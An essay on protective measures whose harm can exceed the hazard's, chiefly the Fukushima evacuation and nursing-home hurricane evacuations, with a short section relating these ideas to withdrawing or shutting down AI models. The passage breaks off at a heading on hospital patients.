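# Protective measures that cause more harm than the hazard, and lessons for AI emergency response

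## What it means for a protective measure to do more harm than the hazard

Authorities protect people from disasters by moving them, closing places, destroying animals or switching systems off, and any of these measures can hurt people the hazard would not have harmed. The standard modern example is the evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the station's power, and three of its six reactors suffered severe core damage and released radioactive material. Late that day the authorities ordered everyone within 3 km to leave, and the next day they extended the order to 20 km, according to UNSCEAR (2020), the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. Between April and June they moved most residents out of areas farther away where a person might receive a dose above 20 millisieverts within a year. By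 May 2012 about 160,000 people had left their homes, some by their own choice, according to Fukushima Prefecture (2026). In a release from the UN Information Service (2021), the committee's chair, Gillian Hirth, noted that nobody had documented harm to residents' health directly caused by radiation. Displacement did kill people, and by the end of 2025 the prefecture had counted 2,348 "disaster-related deaths", compared with 1,831 people killed there directly by the tsunami, according to infoLibre's *Quince años después de Fukushima* (2026).

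That count covers deaths among people whose injuries or illnesses worsened under the strain of living as evacuees, so it can include tsunami survivors as well as people who fled radiation (Jiji Press, *15 Years On*, 2026). *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano et al., 2026) adds that the total may be too low, because local committees certify these deaths without uniform standards and bereaved families have to apply. It also cites a comparison of the three worst-hit prefectures in which Fukushima had the highest proportion of such deaths, possibly because contamination prolonged the evacuation. Mortality studies that compare evacuees' death rates before and after the move provide stronger evidence.

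### Response harm and averted harm

A hazard is the danger itself: radiation, a storm, a disease, a misbehaving AI system. A protective measure is any action that someone takes to reduce exposure to a hazard, such as evacuation, closure, culling, withdrawal or shutdown. Response harm means the deaths, injuries, losses and disruption that the measure causes. Averted harm means the harm the hazard would have done without the measure, less the harm it did with the measure in place. Write H₀ for the hazard's harm without the measure, H₁ for its harm with the measure, and R for response harm. The measure did more harm than good if

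R > H₀ − H₁

Comparing R with H₁ is misleading, even though both can be counted afterwards, because H₁ is the toll among people whom the authorities had already moved out of the way. At Fukushima, that comparison sets some two thousand deaths from the evacuation against none traceable to radiation, which makes the evacuation look absurd.

Suppose engineers fear that a dam above a town will burst, so the mayor evacuates the town. Twenty people die in road accidents and shelters. The dam then bursts and kills three people who stayed behind. The evacuation killed nearly seven times as many people as the flood, but 900 would have drowned if everyone had stayed. The evacuation therefore prevented 897 deaths and caused 20.

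### Misjudgement, false alarm and bad execution

Whether the mayor decided well is a separate question, because she had to choose before anyone knew if the dam would burst. If the engineers put the chance at 10%, the evacuation prevents about 90 deaths on average (a tenth of 897) and causes 20, so ordering it is reasonable. But nine times in ten the dam holds, and the evacuation kills 20 people without saving anyone. A measure like this, which was reasonable on the evidence but proved unnecessary, is a false alarm.

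If the engineers had put the chance at 1%, the expected number of lives saved would have been about nine, compared with the same 20 deaths. The order would then have been a misjudgement, meaning a measure that was wrong on the evidence available at the time, even if the dam had later burst.

If the chance is again 10% and the order is sound, but 150 people die during the move because nobody planned for the hospital, the order was badly executed.

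Misjudgements, bad execution and false alarms look much the same from outside, because evacuees have died and the hazard often turned out to be minor. But they need different remedies. A misjudgement calls for better weighing of evidence, and bad execution calls for vehicles, staff and rehearsals. A false alarm may need nothing except compensation, or a better forecast next time.

Judgement and execution are not always easy to separate, however. If the mayor knew that the hospital had no ambulances, she should have included the 150 deaths in her estimate. In that case the order was wrong when she gave it, because 150 is more than 90, and she should have left the hospital where it was until she could move it safely.

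Fukushima has something of all three. It is hard to call the evacuation order of 12 March a misjudgement. Releases had only just begun, and UNSCEAR records that most of the prefecture's automatic radiation monitors had stopped working for lack of power and communications. Kai, Homma and colleagues (2020) accept in *Radiological protection of people and the environment* that authorities often have to take urgent action in the first phase of an accident with little information, and must rely on their existing plans. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, no plan existed for a release on this scale. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after their evacuation, from causes including kidney failure and hypothermia, because the move interrupted their care and not because of radiation.

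This does not mean the patients should simply have stayed where they were. Matsumoto and colleagues refer to an "excessive response" to the nuclear accident, but they also describe hospitals that were ordered to shelter in place, ran out of staff and supplies, and had to leave in a hurry anyway.

Responders can also fail to carry out a measure, and the resulting harm then counts toward H₁ instead of R. On 16 March officials instructed anyone still within 20 km to take stable iodine, which keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. No one carried out the instruction, because officials believed the area was already empty. Farther away, the prefecture distributed about a million tablets, but there was no uniform practice for taking them.

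The later order, of 22 April, which gave residents of more distant areas a month to leave, is easier to criticise because by then the authorities had measurements and some time to think. They drew the line at 20 mSv a year, the bottom of the 20 to 100 mSv band that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended for emergencies, according to *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?* The order therefore followed expert guidance, but it could still have been a misjudgement if that guidance gave too little weight to the effects of long displacement. An evacuation that is right on the first night can also become wrong as evidence comes in and the displacement continues. On 1 May 2026 the prefecture still counted 22,625 evacuees.

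### Why a small toll does not prove the measure needless

A hazard's toll can be small because a protective measure worked or because the hazard would have done little harm anyway. People who see only the toll tend to conclude that the precautions were unnecessary, a mistake that writers on disasters call the preparedness paradox. Claiming that Fukushima's evacuation was pointless because radiation killed no residents is an example.

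UNSCEAR's scientists found in 2013 that the Fukushima evacuation had helped to prevent a rise in cancer rates (Reuters, 2013). Wolfgang Weiss, a senior member of the committee, said that evacuation and sheltering had cut potential exposure by up to a factor of ten, and that without them cancer rates might have risen over the following decades (SHINE, *Evacuation kept Fukushima cancer rates down*). A contribution to the ICRP's *The Future of Radiological Protection* concludes instead that the radiation hazard did not justify these actions, because the health effects avoided were negligible while the excess deaths and illness were real.

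Both sides make a claim about H₀, which nobody can observe. The best available estimate came later, in UNSCEAR's 2020 report. Its modelling suggests that in the worst-placed municipalities, the evacuation spared adults up to about 40 mSv, roughly 18 years of natural background radiation in Japan, and spared infants' thyroids up to about 500 milligray (a measure of the energy an organ absorbs). These figures seem to support the critic's case for adults, especially the old, who seldom live long enough to develop a radiation cancer decades later, but Weiss has the better case for infants near the plant.

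Even this estimate gives the averted harm as a dose, not a number of lives, because UNSCEAR warns against calculating cancer deaths by adding up very small doses across a large population. The estimate also describes the release that happened, while officials on 12 March had to allow for a worse one.

The paradox does not excuse officials from justifying their decisions. Anyone who orders a protective measure can say afterwards that things would have been worse without it, but that claim is worthless without an estimate of H₀ that is independent of the person making it. A hazard can also appear more harmful than it was. Doctors found far more thyroid cancers than expected among Fukushima's children, but UNSCEAR judged, on the balance of the evidence, that ultrasensitive screening had revealed abnormalities that earlier methods had missed.

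### Risk trade-offs and the rule of justification

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener collected case studies of safety rules that had created new dangers, and called the analysis of such cases risk trade-off analysis. They distinguished the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risk, the chance of a bad outcome that the measure itself causes. In the terms above, the hazard poses the target risk, and response harm is what happens when a countervailing risk comes true.

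Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares regulation to medicine, where doctors have long accepted that treatment injures some patients. One of his examples is the car airbag. By 1997, according to the American road-safety regulator, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. They saved more people than they killed, but the two groups were different. A weaker airbag would spare some children and lose some adults, which only moves harm from one group to the other. An airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat would save more of both.

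Wiener draws this as a frontier, a curve showing the best combinations of protection a society can get with its present means. Better technology or planning pushes the curve outward. Fukushima's evacuation had the same problem as the airbag, because a single order covered both infants, who had the most to gain from leaving quickly, and frail old people, who had the most to lose. Harm of this kind is easy to miss in an average. Life expectancy across the prefecture kept rising after the disaster, according to *Changes in long-term life expectancy and years of life lost* (2025).

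Wiener qualifies his argument in two ways. First, only the increase in risk counts as response harm, so injuries to workers who clean up a toxic site count only to the extent that they exceed what the same people would have suffered in other jobs. The same applies to the deaths of nursing-home residents, some of whom would have died that year at home. Second, he thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, though he admits that this is hard to test.

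Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, go further and argue that the method itself is biased because it counts a rule's side harms but not its side benefits. Their example is the American limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to reduce air pollution but also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. The objection is fair, and it applies to emergencies. An assessment of an evacuation or a shutdown should include any unintended benefits.

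Rascoff and Revesz also sort trade-offs by how the harm comes about. In a direct trade-off, the measure itself causes the harm, as when a bus journey kills a patient. Substitution effects arise when people turn to a replacement that has dangers of its own. Lulling effects arise when people feel protected and take less care. In health-health trade-offs, the cost of a rule makes people poorer and so less healthy. Rascoff and Revesz consider the causal link strong in direct trade-offs and weaker in the other kinds.

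Under the ICRP's principle of justification, which predates the Fukushima accident, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". The principle covers decisions that reduce exposure as well as those that add to it, and the consequences to weigh include risks and costs unrelated to radiation. For emergencies, the test given in the glossary entry in the ICRP's *Justification* is whether an action's benefits outweigh its cost and any harm or damage it does.

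The test requires only a positive net benefit, and the ICRP expressly leaves the search for the best alternative to others. Evacuating a whole town might pass even if evacuating only the families with small children would have done far better. A companion principle, optimisation, is to set the level of protection that gives the widest margin of benefit over harm, but it applies once an action has passed the first test.

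The rule also leaves open what counts as good or harm, and how to compare the two when they fall on different people. Twelve years after the accident, an ICRP task group was still trying to clarify what "more good than harm" means in practice and on what basis to judge it (ICRP, 2023).

### The corresponding terms for AI

A deployed model is an AI model that people or organisations other than its developer already use. Withdrawal means removing or changing access to a deployed model while other systems keep running. A developer might remove the model entirely, block some uses of it, or replace it with an older version. An emergency shutdown, often called a kill switch, rapidly stops an AI system or the computers, networks or power it runs on. A moratorium halts a whole class of AI development or deployment for a set time or until a condition is met. Withdrawals, emergency shutdowns and moratoriums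 are all protective measures in the sense above, and each can cause response harm, starting with the loss of work that depended on the system.

How much harm withdrawing a model can avert depends on how the model reaches its users. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests over the internet. The operator can change the model or cut it off for everyone at once. Other developers publish the weights for download, and anyone can then copy them, run the model on their own machines, modify it and pass it on. The developer can delete the files from its own site, but it cannot recall the copies, which go on working without any connection to the developer. It also cannot recall a copy of a hosted model's weights that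 someone has stolen.

An order to withdraw a downloadable model prevents little harm relative to the harm it causes. Organisations that obey the law lose the use of the model, while a person who means to misuse it keeps a copy. To stop the misuse, the authorities would have to find the machine the copy runs on, or interfere with networks and data centres that also carry a great deal of unrelated work.

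False alarms also do less harm with a hosted model, since the operator can restore access once the alarm has passed. A developer cannot take back published weights, so withholding a downloadable model fully works only before its release, when nobody has yet seen how it behaves in wide use.

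## How the harm of a response is weighed against the harm it prevents

The mayor in the dam example needed a rule that works with probabilities. Let p be the probability that the hazard strikes, H the harm it will do if nobody acts, e the share of H that the measure averts, and C the response harm. H and C have to be in the same unit, such as deaths. Acting averts p × e × H on average and costs C whether or not the hazard strikes, so it pays when

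p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the action threshold, the probability above which the measure should do more good than harm:

p = C / (e × H)

In the dam town H is 900 deaths, the evacuation averts 897 of them and C is 20. The threshold is therefore 20/897, or 2.2%, so the order was sound at a 10% probability and a misjudgement at 1%. If the only road out floods early and half the town cannot use it, e falls to 0.5 and the threshold doubles to 4.4%. If instead the hospital has no ambulances and C rises to 150, the threshold is about 17%. When C is larger than e × H, the threshold exceeds 100% and the measure is unjustified even if the hazard is certain. An extreme H pushes the threshold close to zero, which creates other problems.

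A measure that passes the threshold, or the ICRP's test of justification, is not necessarily the best one available. Suppose the mayor could clear only the streets nearest the river, which would save 720 people but cause five deaths. This smaller evacuation does more good than harm at any probability above 0.7%. Clearing the rest of the town would save 177 more people but cause 15 more deaths, so the extra step is worthwhile only above 15/177, or 8.5%. At 5%, the full evacuation would still do more good than harm, but the smaller one would do better. Measures ordered from narrow to broad in this way make up a graduated response.

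### The value of waiting

The formula assumes the mayor must decide now, but she may be able to wait. Suppose the chance of a burst is 10% and inspectors can find out within six hours whether the dam will fail. If she evacuates at once, the expected toll is 20.3 deaths, 20 in the move and 0.3 from drowning among people who stay behind. If she waits, she has to evacuate only if the inspectors find that the dam will fail, and the expected toll is 2.3. Waiting saves 18 lives on average, even though 10% is well above the threshold.

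This assumes that the dam cannot burst before the inspectors report. If it does, everyone is still at home and 900 people die. Write q for the share of possible bursts that would come during the wait. Waiting pays when

(1 − p) × C > p × q × (e × H − C)

The left side is the saving from avoiding needless evacuations, and the right side is the loss from evacuating too late. With the mayor's numbers, the two are equal when q is about 0.2, so she should not wait if more than about one in five of the possible bursts would come within six hours.

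Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Waiting can also lower C by giving time to find buses, beds and nurses, so it may be worthwhile even when nobody expects to learn anything new about the hazard.

### Repeated false alarms

The formula already counts the deaths in needless evacuations: over ten alarms at 10%, about 200 people die in the moves and 897 escape drowning. It omits the effect of one false alarm on the next. Suppose that after a needless evacuation, 90 people who would have left decide to stay at home next time, and that the next alarm again carries a 10% chance of a burst. The false alarm then costs another nine lives on average. Call this cost F. It arises only if the dam holds, so the threshold becomes

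p = (C + F) / (e × H + F)

which is 29/906, or 3.2% instead of 2.2%. F could also be smaller than this, or even negative, because a false alarm is a rehearsal and the next move may go better for it.

### Evacuation and radiation in days of life

Deaths in a flood and deaths on the road out of town are similar enough to add up. Radiation deaths are harder to compare with evacuation deaths, because radiation causes cancers that appear years or decades later, while an evacuation kills within weeks. Both can be measured by loss of life expectancy, the average length of life a group loses to a risk. If a risk kills one person in a thousand and each victim would otherwise have lived 16 more years, the average loss is about six days. For comparison, lifetime exposure to diesel exhaust in Japan shortens life by about 14 days on average.

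*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) applied this measure to 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes in Minamisoma. The homes were in the area 20 to 30 km from the plant, where the government had told people to shelter indoors. Nobody ordered the homes to evacuate, but all three did within two weeks because of fear of radiation, doubts about the state of the reactors and a shortage of medicines.

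To estimate the harm from the move, the researchers compared the residents' survival in the 90 days after the disaster with survival in the same homes before it. They made the same comparison for two homes in the city of Soma that did not evacuate, to see how much of the loss came from the disaster itself. For radiation, they estimated doses and applied cancer risks based on data from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They then calculated the losses in four scenarios in person-days (one person-day is one person losing one day of life).

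| Scenario | Residents' loss from evacuation | Residents' loss from radiation | Staff's loss from radiation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation on 22 March, as happened | 11,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 11,000 |
| Deliberate evacuation on 20 June, after preparation | unknown | 1.7 | 26 | 27, plus the unknown loss |
| No evacuation, 20 mSv in the first year | none | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
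| No evacuation, 100 mSv in the first year | none | 530 | 5,300 | 5,800 |

Judging by the Soma homes, the shock of the disaster accounted for about 880 of the 11,000 person-days lost. The move accounted for the remaining 10,000 or so, which is 53 days per resident. If residents and staff had stayed until June, the radiation that actually reached Minamisoma would have shortened their lives by a combined 27 person-days. The rapid evacuation therefore took nearly 400 times as many days of life as it saved.

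That comparison uses hindsight, since on 22 March nobody knew how much more radiation would escape. A fairer test is to put the feared outcome into the threshold formula. Suppose the homes expected 100 mSv and leaving would have prevented all of it. Then e × H is 5,800, C is about 10,000 and the threshold is about 175%. Because the threshold is above 100%, even a certain dose of 100 mSv would not have justified leaving the way they did.

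If the radiation losses scale with dose, they reach 11,000 person-days at about 190 mSv. Excluding the share of those 11,000 person-days that came from the disaster itself lowers the dose to about 175 mSv. Both figures extrapolate beyond the highest dose in the study. The study's cancer model curves slightly upwards, so the true dose is probably a little lower.

Murakami and colleagues chose assumptions to understate the harm of evacuation and overstate the harm of radiation. They measured the evacuation's effect over only 90 days, though death rates had not returned to normal by then. They also calculated residents' losses from radiation as if they lived as long as other Japanese people of their age. When they used the survival of a typical group of residents instead, the losses were about ten times smaller.

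The estimate of harm from staying is the weaker part of the comparison. The area was isolated and short of medical supplies, so the residents might have done worse there than the Soma homes suggest. But staying would have had to shorten each resident's life by about 53 days to do as much harm as the evacuation. The comparison also leaves out the harm of the June evacuation, in which residents would have died too, although probably fewer if the receiving homes had been ready.

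The researchers do not blame the nursing homes, which had little information and no evacuation plan. They conclude that there was "surprisingly large" room to make the evacuation safer. In the formula, C depends heavily on preparation, so a threshold calculated for a well-planned move is of little use for a hurried one.

Ninety days is also too short to show all the harm of displacement. In a comparison reported by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, increased diabetes after the disaster reduced life expectancy among people in their forties to seventies about thirty times as much as cancer from radiation did. The association has an interest in that result, but the method it describes was designed to overestimate the cancer risk and underestimate the diabetes risk.

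### The J-value

The J-value (J for judgement), which the engineer Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2006, is meant to show how much money an authority should spend to save days of life. *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (Thomas and Waddington, 2019) defines it as the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend. The maximum comes from a life-quality index that rises with both life expectancy and income. A safety measure raises the index by lengthening lives and lowers it by taking people's money, and the maximum is the sum at which the two changes cancel out. If that sum is £10 million and the authority spends £40 million, J is 4. When J is above 1, the starting presumption is that the authority should not spend the money on that measure.

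The J-value therefore makes the same kind of comparison as the action threshold, but it measures cost in money. If moving people also kills some of them, the analyst has to subtract the life expectancy they lose from the life expectancy gained, or J will make the move look better than it was.

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), applied the method to Chernobyl and Fukushima. They studied relocation, meaning long-term or permanent moves, so their results do not show that evacuating people in the first few nights was wrong. They found it difficult to justify relocating anyone from the area around Fukushima Daiichi, according to the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*. Four and a half years after the accident, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the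 government had moved out had not returned.

For Chernobyl, the method supported relocating people who would lose at least nine months of life expectancy by staying. That came to 31,000 people, or 72,000 if whole communities moved whenever 5% of their residents would lose that much. The Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people in the months after the accident and began a second relocation of 220,000 in 1990. The 900 people most at risk in the second group would have lost about three months by staying, less than the four and a half months the average Londoner loses to air pollution.

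Two other studies in the same project, by mathematicians in Manchester and energy specialists at the Open University, also found little need for permanent relocation. Their agreement provides some support, but less than fully independent studies would, because Thomas led the whole project. The economist Oka reached a similar result using a different method. He calculated that most of Japan's protective measures cost more than 100 million yen per year of life saved.

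Economists have disputed the J-value. In *Review of the J-value literature*, written for Britain's safety regulator, Spackman concluded that the method rests on strong assumptions about what people want and how they behave, and so is harder to defend against informed criticism than established methods. The established British method is the value of a prevented fatality, which is estimated by asking people how they value small changes in their own risk.

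Thomas and Waddington reply that the British figure came from a 1997 survey of only 167 people, and that the survey's own data undermine the technique behind it. They call the J-value "fully objective" and say that data from many countries have validated it. Their criticism of the survey may well be right, but it does not make the J-value objective. How much income a person should give up for a longer life is a value judgment, and anyone who applies one formula to everyone is making that judgment for them. Data on how countries behave cannot show that the judgment is correct.

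Jones-Lee and Chilton, two of the economists behind the British surveys, raised an objection that matters for Fukushima because radiation deaths come years after exposure. Halving a 40-year-old's risk of dying in the year he reaches 80 adds about six times as much to his life expectancy as halving his risk this year. The J-value would therefore favour the later reduction, although he might well prefer the immediate one. Thomas and Waddington answer that the later reduction is 40 times as large and would cost far more, so the J-value would favour the immediate one. Their point about cost is fair, but it does not settle whether a day gained decades from now is worth as much as a day gained soon. If the two reductions cost the same, the J-value would still favour the later one.

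Tatiana Kasperski, Olga Kuchinskaya and Paul Josephson objected to the relocation study in the journal that published it, and Waddington's team responded in *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018). The wider dispute over Chernobyl is partly about the data. *Review of Kate Brown, Manual for Survival* (2020), which cites the objection, contrasts the United Nations bodies' estimate of perhaps 5,000 deaths with the reviewer's own expectation of 10,000 or even 50,000 excess cancers and early deaths. It attributes the uncertainty partly to the difficulty of doing research in the former Soviet Union and to people who obscured the data.

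An error of that size could change the conclusion for some people. If radiation did three times the harm that Waddington and colleagues assumed, the 900 people most at risk in the second relocation would have lost nine months of life expectancy by staying, enough to justify moving them. A tenfold error would also justify moving people with lower doses. But the review offers rough orders of magnitude, not a new estimate of doses, so it justifies testing the result against higher figures but not yet reversing it.

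### What days of life and the J-value leave out

Neither method counts distress. The economists Danzer and Danzer found that Ukrainians more severely affected by Chernobyl had lower well-being and higher rates of depression, and they estimated the annual welfare loss at 6–8% of Ukraine's GDP. Supporters of the J-value agree that distress matters, and PolicyBristol's *Calculating the value of human life* (2018) attributes more harm to unjustified fear and the disruption of relocation than to radiation.

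It is less clear which side of the comparison the distress belongs on. Some of it is harm from the response, because people lost their homes. But people who stayed on contaminated land would also have been afraid, and relief from that fear is a benefit of moving. Danzer and Danzer measured the effect of the whole disaster, so their figure cannot simply go into C.

Adding up individual losses also leaves out what people lose as a community. When enough families leave a village, its school and clinic close for those who stay. The Chernobyl calculation accounted for this by assuming that whole communities would move together, which more than doubled the number of people to relocate. Most of those people would have lost less than nine months of life expectancy by staying.

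Neither calculation accounts for consent. A day of life counts the same for a farmer who knows the dose and accepts the risk of going home as for a neighbour whom officials force to stay away. Murakami and colleagues describe both residents and staff in Minamisoma as having chosen to leave, but a resident who needs help to eat or wash has little choice once the carers go.

The total number of days lost also doesn't show who loses them. The rapid evacuation prevented radiation from shortening the staff's lives by 26 person-days and the residents' by fewer than two, but the residents lost about 10,000 person-days from the evacuation itself. At 100 mSv, a 20-year-old woman on the staff would have lost 49 days of life expectancy, and an 80-year-old resident little more than one. A woman in her eighties who needed only low or moderate care lost about 53 days after the evacuation. But the residents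 could have stayed only if enough carers had stayed with them or others had come to replace them.

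## Moving frail people out of nursing homes and hospitals

A healthy adult can soon recover from ten hours on a bus and three nights on a gymnasium floor, but someone who cannot walk, eat without help or remember why she has left home may never recover. Hyer and Dosa (2017), who study how American nursing homes fare in hurricanes, explained to a US Senate committee how moving harms frail people, but conceded that the causes were not settled.

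Administrators interviewed after Hurricane Katrina described putting residents on school buses to high-school gymnasiums, often without enough staff or supplies. Records and medicines go missing on the way, so the carers at the destination don't know who needs which drug or diet. People with heart failure or chronic lung disease need steady temperatures, regular doses and a nurse who knows them well enough to notice a change. Residents with dementia cannot follow instructions or help with their own care. In *You Just Forge Ahead*, administrators interviewed after Hurricane Irma (2017) described a bus without air conditioning, and 90 to 100 frail residents sleeping on mats for days.

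Some residents have to evacuate twice because homes must leave 48 to 72 hours before a hurricane makes landfall, when the forecast can still be badly wrong. Before Hurricane Irma, many Florida homes moved their residents west, then had to move them again when the storm also turned west. In 2004, one home evacuated from Tampa Bay to Orlando, which Hurricane Charley then hit directly.

### Separating the evacuation from the storm

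Nursing homes that evacuate tend to be the ones in most danger, so comparing their deaths with deaths in homes that stayed is not enough to measure the effect of evacuation. *To Evacuate or Shelter in Place* (Dosa, Hyer and colleagues, 2012) addressed this in two steps. The study covered 36,389 people who had lived for more than 90 days in nursing homes threatened by Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 or Gustav and Ike in 2008. It first compared them with people who had lived in the same homes at the same time of year in the two previous years, when no hurricane came.

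Compared with a normal year, 277 more residents had died by 30 days after the storms, and 579 more by 90 days. There were 872 extra hospital admissions at 30 days and 544 at 90 days, although the paper's discussion gives the 30-day figure as 692. These totals cover both residents who left and residents who stayed, so they measure the effect of the hurricanes, not of the evacuations. Many deaths also go unnoticed. The usual estimate for Katrina was 78 nursing-home deaths, but Dosa and colleagues found 241 excess deaths within 90 days.

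To isolate the effect of evacuating, the researchers used the instrumental variables method, which needs something that affects whether a home evacuates but doesn't otherwise affect residents' health. They mainly used each home's distance from the storm's path as forecast 48 hours before landfall. If two homes went through similar weather, the one nearer the forecast path was more likely to evacuate. After adjusting for wind speed, the storm's actual path and residents' illnesses, if more residents die in homes that evacuated because of the forecast, the move is the likely reason.

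| Storm | Extra deaths within 90 days per 1,000 residents evacuated | Extra residents admitted to hospital within 90 days per 1,000 evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Katrina | 53 | 83 |
| Rita | 38 | 51 |
| Gustav | 27 | 40 |
| Ike | 34 | 18 |

The effect on deaths was about as large as that of having heart failure. Chance is unlikely to explain the deaths in any of the four storms, but only Katrina's hospital figure is statistically significant by the usual standard.

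The forecast strongly predicted evacuation for Rita but only moderately for the other storms, so the estimates for those storms are less reliable. The results also describe homes whose decision depended on the forecast, and provide little evidence about shoreline homes that would have evacuated anyway.

Gustav is the most useful of the four because it was nearly a false alarm. Forecasters expected a major hurricane, and more than 80% of the threatened nursing homes evacuated, moving 5,036 residents in the study. The storm weakened before landfall and did comparatively little damage. The evacuation killed about 136 of those residents, or 27 per 1,000, though the margin of error runs from fewer than ten deaths to more than 260.

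Because the storm itself did so little harm, Gustav's figure of 2.7% of residents is also a fair estimate of C, the response harm in the threshold formula. This estimate fits the emergency managers' saying "run from the surge; hide from the wind". Suppose a storm surge would drown half the people in a low-lying home if they stayed. Evacuating beforehand is worthwhile if the probability of the surge is above 5.4%. In a solid building on high ground, where the storm might kill one resident in a hundred, the move would do more harm than the storm.

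### Which residents the move harms most

Evacuation seems to harm residents with severe dementia most. *The Effects of Evacuation on Nursing Home Residents With Dementia* (Brown, Dosa and colleagues, 2012) used three years of data from the 119 homes in Hurricane Gustav's path to compare changes in death rates between homes that evacuated and homes that stayed. Among residents with severe dementia, evacuation was associated with 2.8 more deaths per 100 residents at 30 days and 3.9 more at 90 days. The study found no clear effect among other residents.

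The researchers describe the 30-day result as a 218% increase, and McKnight's, a nursing-home trade publication, repeated the figure in *hurricane evacuations greatly increase risk of death for nursing home dementia patients*. The figure appears to be a mistake. About 2.4% of all residents in the study died within 30 days, and adding 2.8 points gives 5.2%, which is roughly 218% *of* the average rate, or an increase of about 118%. That is still more than double the average rate, but the average resident was healthier than one with severe dementia.

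A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes death rates in the two groups of homes would have moved together if nobody had evacuated, and in the year before Gustav they did not. Among residents with severe dementia, the 30-day death rate rose from 3.3% to 4.9% in the homes that later evacuated and fell from 4.0% to 2.8% in those that stayed. Some of the further rise to 6.7% after the storm may therefore be unrelated to the move. The direction of the result is believable, since these residents are the least able to cope with a strange place, but I would not rely on its size.

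*Effect of Forced Transitions on the Most Functionally Impaired Nursing Home Residents* (Thomas, Dosa et al., 2012) covers 1,662 people in Hurricane Gustav's path who depended on staff for almost everything. Evacuation sent eight more in every hundred to hospital within 30 days. Deaths also rose, but the group was too small to rule out chance. The study found no significant harm to less dependent residents.

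This suggests that a home could move some residents and keep others. Hyer and Dosa recommend this, saying evacuation should not be "all or nothing". For example, a patient on dialysis might leave early while someone in stable health stays. But a home can't decide who should go by frailty alone, because the residents most harmed by a move are often the ones who would suffer most if the power failed.

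### Irma and later storms

The research on Hurricane Irma includes more people but provides less evidence about evacuation. *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* covers 61,564 Florida nursing-home residents and reports 262 extra deaths at 30 days and 433 at 90 days, compared with 2015. The official toll for Florida's whole population was 123. Like the 579 deaths in the earlier storms, the extra deaths include both residents who left and those who stayed.

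*The Relationship Between Evacuation and Health Care Outcomes Among Assisted Living Residents* (Hua, Patel and colleagues, 2024) compared residents who evacuated with those who stayed. Assisted living residents usually need less help than nursing-home residents. Of 25,130 residents aged 65 or over, 3,402 evacuated, and the researchers matched each evacuee with up to four similar residents who stayed. Evacuees had 16% higher odds of an emergency-department visit within 30 days and 51% higher odds of a nursing-home visit. Deaths and hospital admissions did not differ significantly.

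This fits the pattern in Gustav, where the move did not measurably harm the less dependent residents. However, matching can only balance traits the researchers could observe. Families may have taken the less frail residents away, which would make evacuation look safer than it was.

### Five homes in Minamisoma

Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, provide the best evidence on how much it matters how a move is carried out. They collected records for 715 people admitted to five nursing homes in Minamisoma in the five years before the disaster. Of the 328 living there on 11 March 2011, 75 died during the follow-up, which ran to about the end of the year in most homes. The death rate was 2.7 times the rate before the earthquake.

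The average does not show the large differences between the homes. The table gives each home's hazard ratio, which is the risk of dying after the earthquake divided by the risk before it, adjusted for age, sex and level of care. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Home | Deaths among residents | Hazard ratio | Average moves per resident | Food and heating before leaving | Suitable vehicles and government help | Continuity of care after the move |
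|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 of 72 | 2.88 | 2.9 | no | no | poor |
| 2 | 12 of 50 | 2.40 | 2.6 | no | no | poor |
| 3 | 9 of 50 | 1.39 | 3.1 | yes | no | poor |
| 4 | 25 of 69 | 2.37 | 1.7 | yes | yes | good |
| 5 | 6 of 87 | 0.77 | 1.0 | yes | yes | good |

Homes 1, 2 and 3 evacuated on 19 March without government support and travelled about 300 km. The places that took them in were not ready. Residents slept on thin floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Home 5 moved its residents once, about 240 km, in proper vehicles and with government help, and its death rate did not rise.

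Good conduct may not have been what saved the residents of Home 5. Home 4 also had suitable vehicles, official help and good continuity of care, yet more than a third of its residents died. They were frailer and often in and out of hospital, whereas Home 5 was a rehabilitation centre with its own medical service. The researchers had no full health records, so they could not separate the effect of frailty from that of how each home carried out its move. Home 3's result is also less encouraging than it looks, because with only nine deaths its true ratio could be anywhere between 0.7 and 2.8.

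Two other findings suggest that the way residents were moved mattered. The first move carried about twice the risk of later ones, and distance made no measurable difference, so the length of the ride was probably not the cause. A hurried departure to an unprepared building explains the pattern better, although the frailest residents may also have died after the first move, leaving only hardier ones to move again.

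Nomura and colleagues studied only homes that evacuated. The study by Murakami and colleagues partly fills that gap by including homes in Soma that did not, and these suggest that the earthquake and tsunami alone caused only a small share of the loss. So the decision to evacuate mattered a great deal, and the five homes in the Nomura study give good reason to think that how the evacuation was carried out mattered too. Those five homes are too few and too different from one another to show which mattered more.

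In 2006, 54 of the prefecture's 59 municipalities reported having evacuation strategies for elderly people. These plans did not help much, and some homes still evacuated without coordinating with the prefecture.

### The hospital patients

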